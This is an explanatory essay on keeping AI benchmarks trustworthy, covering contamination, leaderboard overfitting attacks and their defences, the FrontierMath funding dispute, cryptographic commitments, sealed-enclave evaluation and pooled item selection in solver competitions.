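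The ARC Prize team's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC-AGI stores colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC-AGI material, but that material has been on the web since 2019, and the test doesn't suggest that Google had seen the hidden tasks. Such training is closer to practice for a known kind of task than to contamination. The team concedes that it can't tell how much the training helped or whether Google intended it.

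For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation responded by publishing only 25 games and deliberately making the hidden ones different. It reasons that a hidden test measures a general ability only if developers can't infer from the public examples what to practise.

The foundation supports this with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other public games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that preparation for known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones, but the harness did carry over to one of these two games, neither of which was among the original three. A more cautious reading is that the benefit is unpredictable, and that hidden games need to differ from one another as well as from the public ones.

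### What repeated scoring gives away

Reporting scores also weakens secrecy. A developer can learn something about the hidden answers from each score, even if no item leaves the organisers' computer. According to Chollet and colleagues, four contests had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the end of 2024.

A could abuse this without building a model or even reading the questions. Suppose the 500 items are all yes-or-no questions, and A submits a sheet of random answers. On average 250 will be right, but a given sheet will usually get a few more or a few fewer by luck. If the sheet scores below half, A reverses every answer, which puts it above half. A does this with 100 random sheets and then takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each sheet is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined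 sheet will get about 64% right, or about 76% with 400 sheets. On new questions, the method would score 50%.

Honest developers can do something similar without meaning to. They keep a change if the score goes up and drop it if the score goes down. Some of the changes they keep will have helped only on these particular test items.

*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes a leaderboard designed to give away less information. The organisers choose a step, say 3 percentage points, and treat each submission as follows.

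1. They score the submission on the hidden items without showing the result.
2. If the score beats the best one shown so far by more than the step, they round it to the nearest multiple of the step and show it.
3. Otherwise, they show the old best score again.

Suppose A's first submission scores 60.4%, and A sees 60%. The next two score 61.8% and 62.6%, but A still sees 60% because neither is above 63%. A fourth scores 64%, and A sees 63%.

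This makes the attack with random sheets very slow. The attack works only if A learns whether each sheet scored above or below half, and A learns almost nothing from a sheet that doesn't change the leaderboard. If the leaderboard already shows 51%, a random sheet has to score more than 54% to change it, which happens about one time in 30. After that, a sheet has to score more than 57%, which happens about one time in 1,300.

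Blum and Hardt prove that the best score shown will be close to the true score of the best submission, and that the possible error grows only very slowly with the number of submissions. The drawback is that developers don't see small improvements, even real ones. Halving the possible error takes roughly eight times as many test items.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues also published in 2015, compares a model's score on a practice set with its score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer gets only the practice score, which reveals very little about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. The hidden set therefore wears out mainly when somebody has overfitted the practice set.

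ARC Prize chose a simpler remedy. During an ARC-AGI-2 contest, the leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private tasks, but the final ranking depends on the private ones. Entrants can overfit the semi-private tasks, but they learn nothing about the private ones by doing so. Kaggle has long split its hidden data the same way, which makes it possible to check how much entrants overfit.

Ordinary contestants, who submit real models rather than random answer sheets, seem to extract surprisingly little from their scores. Sculley and colleagues cite a 2019 study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests by Rebecca Roelofs and others. It found that rankings on the leaderboard contestants could see were a very good guide to rankings on data they had never had scores for.

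The same may not hold for small AI benchmarks. The attack with 100 random answer sheets scores about 64% on a test of 500 questions, but would score only about 51% on one of 50,000. Overfitting through feedback is therefore mainly a danger for small tests, and many of the expert-written tests for today's models are small. ARC-AGI-1, for example, had only 100 private tasks. Random answer sheets wouldn't work there, because nobody guesses a whole grid correctly, but keeping changes that raised the score by luck would.

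### Why secrecy might discourage gaming

Secrecy keeps developers from seeing the test. Truong and colleagues argue that it also changes what developers want to do, drawing on economic models of how people respond to incentives.

The argument depends on two assumptions that seem safe. The organisers set the rules of the benchmark before developers decide how to build their models, and developers care about the score because a high one brings attention and investment.

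It then assumes that developers put their effort where it gains the most points. They can improve the model, or they can game the test, which raises the score without improving the model. Gaming takes little effort when the items are public, but hiding them greatly reduces the points it gains. Suppose the organisers draw the 500 items at random from a secret pool of 10,000, and A gets hold of 100 items from the pool. Only about five of them will be on the test, so A gains 0.4 points, compared with 8 if it had known 100 of the actual test items. Truong's team cites a result by Braverman and Garg (2020) that supports this step. In Braverman and Garg's model, the best balance between accurate scores and effort wasted on influencing them requires some randomness in the scoring.

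Keeping a test set secret is a convincing safeguard against training on its individual items, but a weaker one against training on the kinds of items it contains. A developer who knows what the puzzles look like can train on many similar ones, and that works just as well if the test items are secret. Whether this training counts as gaming or improvement depends on whether the model also gets better at anything else.

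The last step is hiding how much each part of the test counts. Ederer and others (2018) study an employer who announces that one of two sets of weights will apply, without saying which. Workers then have to spread their effort instead of concentrating on what counts most. The weights on coding and mathematics in a benchmark, for example, could be hidden in the same way. The result holds only if workers know their own strengths better than the employer does and dislike risk. The first condition is probably true of AI developers, but the second is doubtful, because a company that can choose which scores to advertise may not mind an unpredictable test.

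The team therefore concludes that organisers should keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. Content means the questions, the answers and the rule for combining results into one score. Design means what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The line between them is not quite clear, since the team also lists scoring criteria among the things to publish. Hiding the weights used in the combined score may keep developers from specialising, but a reader who doesn't know how much coding counts, for example, can't tell what the score means.

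The team acknowledges that openness can be better if developers respond to the rules by improving their models rather than gaming the test. So the argument gives organisers a good reason to hide individual test items and a weaker one to hide anything else, but it doesn't show that more secrecy is always better.

### Do hidden tests last longer?

The main evidence against relying on secrecy comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Across 60 benchmarks, the paper found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that their scores no longer show which is better.

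The team measures this with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. For a test with *n* items, it first estimates how much of the difference between them could be noise:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The usual formula divides by *n*, but the team uses √n to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The index is then

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²).

The index is close to 1 if the five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 if they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

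Saturation and contamination are different things, and contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. On a fair test, the five equal developers in the running example score between about 57.5% and 62.5%, for an index of 0.89. If A's model has memorised 100 items and scores 68%, the scores spread out and the index falls to about 0.6. If the same items leaked to all five developers, their scores would bunch together again at a higher level. A benchmark can also saturate without any leak, because several models have become very good at it.

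The comparison is also weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So on a simple count, even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, that would not have been strong evidence that secrecy helps. The team writes that its data reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but it would be fairer to say that the data can't settle the question. The study also measures how saturated each benchmark was at one point in time, not how quickly it became saturated.

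The study's positive findings also have caveats. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the index gives the same difference in scores more weight when *n* is larger. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and the team suggests that this is because developers gradually adapt to a fixed format. That fits the experience with ARC-AGI, but models also improved a great deal over the same years, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

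Its practical advice that organisers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful is still sound. ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence for this than the statistics are. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 24.03% in the 2025 contest to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning programs can run offline, so company logs don't explain the rise. Practice on similar tasks may explain some of it, since the 2025 winner had already relied heavily on artificial training tasks.

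Secrecy can help keep scores honest, but a test that nearly every model passes needs harder items. Even ARC Prize's yearly replacements may come too slowly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on its semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had reached 62.7% by September, with a harness that let it carry notes forward. In December, Faisal reported a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing long conversations.

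## Control of the test set, and how outsiders can check it

When a test is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. If an organisation announces that developer A's model got 340 of 500 hidden items right, a reader can't find out whether A had a copy of the test. Organisers often answer such doubts by calling their benchmark independent, but it can still depend on developers in some respects.

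### Eight separate rights

Control of a benchmark includes at least eight rights, which different parties can hold.

- *Funding.* Whoever pays can set conditions and decide whether there will be another edition.
- *Ownership.* The owner decides who may copy, share or release the items.
- *Writing.* The writers know the items and answers before anyone else does.
- *Seeing.* Anyone with a copy can train a model on it, or use it to choose between versions of a model.
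- *Selecting.* A developer who picks the items can favour its own model even if every item is sound.
- *Running.* Whoever runs the test chooses the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts.
- *Scoring.* The scorer decides what counts as a correct answer.
- *Publishing.* Somebody decides which scores and items come out, and when.

Sometimes a developer holds all eight. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a coding benchmark it keeps internal. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI compared this score only with its own previous model's 68.5%, and disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how anyone had checked it. The score may be accurate, but outsiders have little way to verify or interpret it.

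First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own research. In the third round, thirty expert reviewers graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them (First Proof, 2026). The organisers then published the problems, solutions, referees' reports and system logs. One of the harnesses came from Anthropic, so a developer still had some part in running the test. That seems harmless, because the organisers disclosed it and anyone can read the logs.

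Most benchmarks fall somewhere in between, and the best-documented case is FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, press reports said the problems were being kept unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%, when no other model had scored much above 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

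Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and comments by its staff describe roughly this division of rights:

| Right | Holder |
|---|---|
| Funding | OpenAI |
| Ownership | OpenAI |
| Writing and selecting | Epoch AI and the mathematicians it hired |
| Seeing | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for all but a held-out part |
| Running and scoring | Epoch AI for any model, OpenAI for its own |
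| Publishing scores | Epoch AI for its own runs, OpenAI for its own |
| Sharing problems | Epoch AI only with OpenAI's written permission |

Many of the mathematicians didn't know this. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to even email about the problems, while OpenAI was entitled to a copy. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later stated that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected OpenAI's name but not the existence of a sponsor. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that a company was providing funding, without naming it, and accepts the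 blame for not telling the rest. It had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its involvement before the November announcement, and got it shortly before the o3 launch.

OpenAI says it didn't train on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and didn't use the problems to guide the development of o3. Besiroglu only partly supported this, reporting a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material and a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that the held-out set was still in development. Glazer personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

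Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought the promise not to train missed the point, since a developer can gain a lot just by measuring its models on the test. In the running example, A could keep such a promise and still use the 500 items to pick the best of ten versions of its model. B to E couldn't, because they have no copy. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the test items or used them to choose a version, but the arrangement is a problem because outsiders can't rule out either.

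The held-out part should help with this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by the time GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports results for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro.

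| Model and part of the test | Solutions known to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, though, the gap is in the direction expected if access had helped, and with only 53 held-out problems, it would have to be about 15 points to be significant.

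On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received, and Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That's true, but the result doesn't rule over-fitting out. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's in that direction would turn up only about one time in 50. More likely, the held-out problems happen to be easier for models. In that case, OpenAI's access to the other problems could have raised its models' scores on them, but not enough to close the gap. A better check would be to compare OpenAI's models with other companies' models on the same two groups. Those companies have no access to either group, so the gap between their models' scores on the two would show how much of the difference comes from the problems themselves.

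### The right to run the test

A developer's score can also differ from an outsider's without any leak. When OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, while OpenAI had announced 25%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the gap mainly to computing power. OpenAI had tested a version of o3 with more computing power than the one it later sold, and its December results had also included a lower figure. Both numbers may have been honest measurements, but OpenAI could choose the conditions of its own run and which number to put in the headline, and that made a difference of about 15 points.

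On GPQA Diamond, the gaps were much smaller, and none of the eight published scores that Epoch AI checked differed significantly from its own runs. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% published against 67% in Epoch AI's run. The largest in the other direction was for Mistral Large, with 48.6% published against 51.3%. Mistral hadn't reported a score for that model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. On average, the published scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's.

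The significance test was rather lenient. Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as one would expect from drawing 198 questions at random, so the test allows for luck in which questions were drawn. That luck can't have caused the gaps, because both sides used the same 198 questions. Still, most of the gaps are small by any standard.

The comparison tests only the rights to run and score. It would catch a developer who used a special version of the model, a generous grader or the best of many attempts, if the gain was big enough. It can't detect contamination, for the reason given earlier, or show how companies choose which benchmarks to report. GPQA Diamond is also a multiple-choice test, so a clever harness makes little difference. On benchmarks where the harness matters more, an honest developer's score could easily differ from an outsider's.

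### Neutral and commercial hosts

One way to limit developers' rights over a test set is to give most of those rights to a host with nothing to sell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done this for years with face recognition. Any vendor may submit software, and NIST runs all of it on the same hidden photographs. NIST publishes detailed reports on error rates, including differences between demographic groups, and often keeps the photographs secret even after the test. Truong and colleagues call this testing the gold standard in its field, largely because a government institute has no commercial stake in who wins.

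It's hard to copy this for chatbots, because the leading developers don't hand over their models. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI companies, runs AILuminate, a test of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests, and keeps part of it private. Its medical platform, MedPerf, lets hospitals have models evaluated on patient records that never leave the building. A consortium is less neutral than a government institute, since some of its members make the models under test, but no single developer owns it.

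Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards look much like NIST's tests. Experts write the items, and Scale AI keeps them hidden and excludes models that may already have seen the prompts. But Scale AI's main business is supplying training data to AI developers. Truong's team worries that the training data and the test items may resemble each other, which would help Scale AI's customers even if nobody intended it. If A bought 10,000 exercises from the people who also wrote the 500 test items, A's model would have trained on exercises very similar to the test items without seeing any of them. B to E could complain that this was unfair, but they couldn't point to a leak. Because Scale AI ranks its own customers, it also has an obvious reason not to upset the big ones.

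Epoch AI doesn't clearly belong to either group. Its *Our funding* shows that it gets most of its funding from donations, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. But it has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, in several cases on evaluations or benchmarks. It now promises to disclose every sponsorship and data access agreement with industry. That's a real improvement on 2024, although disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

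Truong's team proposes the rule mentioned earlier, to keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. Publishing the design is meant to build trust. The team's model is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Critics can therefore argue about what the SAT measures without having seen the upcoming questions. Stanford's HELM benchmark does well on design but publishes its content too, which leaves it open to contamination. SEAL hides its content well but, in the team's rating, discloses too little about its design.

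This is a sensible default that most hosts could easily adopt. But public design works better for the SAT than it would for most AI benchmarks, because the College Board can follow pupils to university and see how they do. Few AI benchmarks have an outcome like that to check against. Without one, readers can learn from published design documents what the organisers meant to measure, but they still have to trust that the hidden items measure it.

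### Committing to a file

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The simplest tool is a commitment, which lets organisers prove later that they haven't changed a file, without showing it to anyone now. For the 500-item test, a commitment would work as follows.

1. The organisers put the items, the answers and the checking programs into one file, and add a long random string.
2. They run the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. With the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to get from the code back to an unguessable file, or to make another file with the same code.
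3. They publish the code somewhere that records the date and that they can't edit afterwards.
4. They test the models.
5. When they retire the items, they publish the file with its random string. Anyone can hash it and check that the code is the same.

The random string stops A from working out the contents of a short file by guessing. If the organisers committed only to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there would be just 1,024 possible files, and A could hash each one until it found a match. With a secret random string in the file, A would have to guess the string as well, which makes the search impractical.

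The SAT Competition, a contest for programs called solvers that decide whether a logical formula can be true, used commitments to deal with a conflict of interest. Some of the organisers wanted to enter their own solvers, although they would be receiving everyone else's solvers and the test problems. The rules of the SAT Competition (2013) required them to publish a hash of their source code before April 21 and then enter exactly that version. Anyone could then check that the organisers had finished their solvers before they had access to other people's submissions. The same rule would work for an AI developer that helps to run a benchmark.

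The hash function in the rules was MD5, which was already a poor choice. Since 2004, researchers have known how to make pairs of different files with the same MD5 code. An organiser could have prepared two solvers with matching codes and chosen between them after seeing the competition. But both had to exist before the deadline, so the organiser still couldn't have written a new solver to suit the test problems.

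First Proof has done something similar with encryption. For its first round in February 2026, 11 mathematicians contributed problems from their research and uploaded encrypted proofs, Scientific American reports. The key was due on February 13, which gave AI systems a week to try the problems, according to United Nations University. Readers could check afterwards that the mathematicians already had the proofs when the round began. PeerBench, a proposed platform for pooled tests, also relies on commitments. Organisers can also make a separate commitment for each item, so that retiring ten items from a 500-item test doesn't expose the other 490.

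Even with commitments, an organiser who favoured A could commit to ten different test sets, try A's model on all of them, and later open only the one on which it did best. Every hash would match its test set, and A would gain about 3.4 points, the same as from publishing the best of ten runs. To prevent this, organisers have to announce in advance that each edition has only one commitment, and treat a commitment they never open as a failed test.

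The date on the commitment shows that the items existed by then, but A could have received a copy the day before.

### Publishing hashed answers

Organisers can use hashes to let anyone take a test without giving away the answers. In a scheme called hashmarking, they publish each question with a hash of its answer. A developer then hashes its model's answer and looks for a match, much as a website checks a password without storing it. The scheme is meant for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, where a public answer key would do harm.

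The scheme also includes a quality check. Several experts answer each question separately and submit only hashes of their answers. An auditor can then drop any question whose hashes differ, without learning the answers.

But a hash matches only if every character of the answer is the same, so the scheme needs questions with one short, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answers also have to be hard to guess. Organisers can use a deliberately slow hash function, but even if each guess took a minute, a developer could find the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions with four options in about 33 hours on one processor core. A developer can also narrow the guesses by having a model list its hundred most likely answers to each question.

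The bigger problem for a ranking is that developers mark their own work. Developer A can claim any score it likes, and hashed answers don't let anyone else verify it. The questions are also public, so A can pay experts to answer them. Hashmarking is therefore useful for developers who want to know what their models can do, but it doesn't catch those who cheat.

### Sealed computers

A hidden test has to run on someone's computers, so usually one side gets to see what the other would like to keep secret. Many organisers rely on a promise from the developer. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy protection in AI agents that operate computer screens, runs its private part through the developer's own service. The developer must agree not to train on the items, let staff inspect them, or keep them beyond the brief logs that the service needs to work. The organisers fix the version of the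 data, the prompts and the judging model for each evaluation, and publish only overall scores. Outsiders can check most of this from the records, but not whether the developer kept its promise.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system with five arrangements for testing a model. Three rely on trusting the developer (who gets the test items), the test's owner (who gets the model) or a third party (who gets both). The other two replace most of this trust with technology.

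One method uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The model and the test items go in encrypted, and only the results come out. The other method is secure multi-party computation, in which the developer and the test's owner each keep their data on their own machines. The machines compute the model's answers together by exchanging messages that look like random numbers.

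Multi-party computation requires less trust than an enclave but is far slower and transfers far more data. Rajore's team measured both on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a test of 5,153 items. An enclave took about 1% longer per item than an ordinary computer. Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per item instead of 0.05, so the whole test would take more than 17 hours instead of about five minutes. It also sent about 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines, compared with 26 for the other methods. Both sides have to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret, and the most efficient versions rely on both sides following the protocol honestly. Of the two methods, only enclaves are realistic for today's largest models.

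*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a public record. Its enclave hashes the model, the test code and the items, then signs a statement linking these hashes to the score. Users can later ask for proof that the model answering them has the same hash. This would stop a developer from testing one model and selling another, which neither a commitment to the items nor an honest host can do alone.

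The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor without one. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A provably genuine score may therefore come from a weaker model than the one people use.

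Newer hardware removes much of the cost. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report what they believe to be the first test of one organisation's proprietary model on another's closed benchmark with both kept secret. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the items were private prompts from AILuminate. An earlier trial, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data. The new procedure works roughly like this:

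1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software running in the enclave. Each side compares it with the hash of software it has inspected, or has had someone inspect, and stops if they differ.
3. If necessary, each side shares a dummy version of its model or its test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
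4. Both upload their real files in encrypted form. No code runs until both have approved it.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the overall results, and then shuts down.

Approving code is difficult when each side wants to keep parts of its own code secret. The solution is to let a developer black out those parts while software checks that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

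Trask's team puts the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure from earlier work by others, which is low enough for routine use. But the pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models. The largest models need many processors at once, and Schnabl's team noted in 2025 that enclaves didn't yet support that.

The method also requires some trust. Somebody could break the secrecy if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer worked together, or if the chip had a flaw. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and employs half of the paper's 30 authors, so MLCommons was relying on the chipmakers to keep its prompts from Google. That is still much better than sending the prompts to Google's ordinary servers, and using a different cloud company would have been an easy improvement. Schnabl's team suggests running the same test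 on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which result to believe. But each additional machine holds another copy of the items, and one faulty machine is enough to leak them.

### Sealing the judges' scores

Some answers, such as essays, have no key, so organisers often use AI models as judges. A judge that is told who wrote an answer may score it higher or lower for that reason. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes a commitment for the scores instead of the items. The judge scores an anonymous answer, combines the score with a secret random string, and publishes a hash of the two on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. The judge is told who wrote the answer only after the hash is published. It then reveals the score and the string, and a program checks them against the hash.

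To test whether judges need author names hidden, Pardasani and Singh had seven models score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote them. No model judged its own answers. They report that names made little difference on factual questions and more on sensitive ones. When the names were shown, for example, GLM 5.1 raised its score for the Indian model Sarvam M by 7 points on questions about the international contest over computer chips, and Llama 3.3 70B raised its score for OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B by 1.56 points on political questions.

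The pilot is too small to support much of this. The second result rests on nine questions. The two main comparisons, one on factual and one on subjective questions, cover 36 pairs of judge and author. Three pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about two. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the paper's formula subtracts the score with the name from the anonymous one, while the text describes a positive result as a bonus for the named author. Hiding the names still makes sense, because it takes almost no effort and other studies have found that models favour their own answers.

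The blockchain proves only that the judge committed to its score before the official reveal. It can't show that the judge didn't already know who the author was. A judge might recognise an author's style, or whoever runs the judge might already know who the author is.

### Checking items that nobody may see

All these methods protect a file or a score from tampering, but they don't check whether the items are correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Companies had by then been advertising their scores on this test for a year and a half. The corrected version came out in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A commitment made in 2024 would have proved that the problems, including the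 faulty ones, had not been changed since.

The organisers also can't be sure that an item is new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known of the paper. An enclave can't prevent this, because the paper was published before anyone wrote the item.

Public items at least give outsiders a chance to find mistakes. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, has a public part. OpenAI audited that part in July 2026, with five engineers reviewing each suspicious task. It found that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, but it didn't say which tasks were broken, so nobody else could correct their scores. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail listing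 what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what the organisers did about leaks. The audit trail would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants companies' internal benchmarks to meet the same standard.

Organisers of a hidden test can go further by revealing and retiring a small random sample of its items. If a third of the items are faulty, ten items drawn at random have a 98% chance of including at least one bad one. The organisers must not control the draw, or they could pick their ten best. They could commit to each item separately, then use a public lottery held afterwards to choose which ones to reveal. Outside experts would still have to find the mistakes, and a single problem can take a specialist several days.

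## Pooling test items from many contributors

When one host writes a whole test, readers have to trust that host about every item. With pooling, many contributors write the items, each contributor knows only a small part of the test, and a published procedure determines which items get in. Contests between logic solvers have pooled items this way for years, so there is some record of what the procedure prevents and where it fails.

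### From the call for items to retirement

Suppose 25 contributors supply the 500 items in the running example. The contributors may include developers A to E, though people disagree about whether they should. The organisers would go through nine steps.

1. *Call for items.* The organisers publish the format, the deadline and the program that will choose the items before anyone submits. After that, they can't bend the rules to suit a contributor or model they favour.
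2. *Proof of novelty.* Contributors document where each item came from and how they made it, and the organisers search for earlier copies. This keeps out old items that models may have trained on. It can't show that a contributor never passed the item to a developer.
3. *Check of answers.* A program verifies the answer, or a second person solves the item without seeing it. Besides honest mistakes, this catches sabotage. A contributor could supply a wrong answer on purpose and tell only A, whose model would then earn a point that no honest model could.
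4. *Removal of duplicates.* Otherwise, a contributor who knows that A's model is good at one problem could submit it 20 times in different wording.
5. *Difficulty screen.* The organisers drop items that an old or weak system solves easily, so contributors can't fill their share with trivial ones.
6. *Quota per contributor.* Nobody gets more than 20 items into the test. If A's model knew A's own 20 items by heart, it would gain 1.6 points, compared with 8 points for 100 items.
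7. *Random draw.* A computer picks from the items that are left, so the organisers can't choose the ones that suit a favourite.
8. *Sealing.* The organisers publish a commitment to the final file and keep the items from developers until they have tested the models. Nobody can then swap items after seeing the first scores.
9. *Retirement.* After the test, the organisers publish the items and stop scoring models on them. Outsiders can look for faults, and a developer whose servers logged the items gains nothing in the next round.

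The random draw depends on its seed, the number from which the computer derives its choices. An organiser who can pick the seed can try many and keep the one whose draw looks best for A. SMT-COMP, a contest for solvers that handle a richer kind of logic, avoided this in one edition by computing its seed from the opening value of a New York stock index three days after the final deadline for solvers. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) gives the selection program of another sister contest and the seed, 2026, so anyone can repeat the draw. Because the number is such an obvious choice, the organisers are unlikely to have found it by trying many seeds. A contributor could have guessed it, but would also have needed the full list of candidate files to exploit the guess.

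### The SAT Competition

In the SAT Competition, the test items are logical formulas, which the organisers call instances. A solver must find values that make the formula true or prove that there are none. For example, "(a or b) and (not-a or b)" is true whenever b is true, but adding "and not-b" makes it impossible to satisfy. Many instances encode practical tasks, such as verifying hardware or timetabling.

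Since 2017, every team in the main track has had to bring 20 instances that no earlier competition used. At least ten of them should be hard enough that MiniSat, an old standard solver, doesn't finish within a minute, but easy enough that the team's own solver can finish within an hour.

*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes in full how the organisers chose among the 1,260 new instances that 27 contributors submitted for the 2020 competition.

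1. They dropped every instance that MiniSat solved in under ten minutes, which left 1,012.
2. From each contributor, they drew at random up to seven instances known to be satisfiable and up to seven known to be unsatisfiable.
3. If this gave fewer than 14, they topped it up with instances whose answer nobody knew yet. They had chosen 14 as the limit because it yielded at least 300 instances in total.
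4. The result was 308 instances. They removed eight satisfiable ones at random to get 300.
5. They added 100 instances from earlier competitions, chosen so that the final 400 included 135 known to be satisfiable and 135 known to be unsatisfiable.

The quota cut two contributors' share of the instances from 46% (580 of the 1,260 submitted) to 9% (28 of the 300 chosen). One contributor submitted 40 instances of a colouring puzzle and got none into the test, apparently because MiniSat solved them all too quickly to pass the difficulty screen. The rules had asked for instances that take MiniSat a minute, but the screen required ten minutes, and Froleyks and colleagues admit that the two limits should perhaps have matched.

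A quota of 14 in 400 still leaves a contributor some influence. The ranking uses each solver's average time and counts an unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds, so one instance can change the gap between two solvers by at most 25 seconds. In 2020, the winner, Kissat-sat, was 253 seconds ahead of the runner-up. To produce that lead, a contributor would have needed at least 11 instances that Kissat-sat solved almost instantly and the runner-up couldn't solve at all. That is far-fetched, but in a closer contest a few such instances would be enough.

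Balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances probably mattered more. The runner-up, Relaxed-newTech, did best on satisfiable instances, while another version of Kissat did best on unsatisfiable ones. A test with many more satisfiable instances could therefore have had a different winner, even if every instance was sound.

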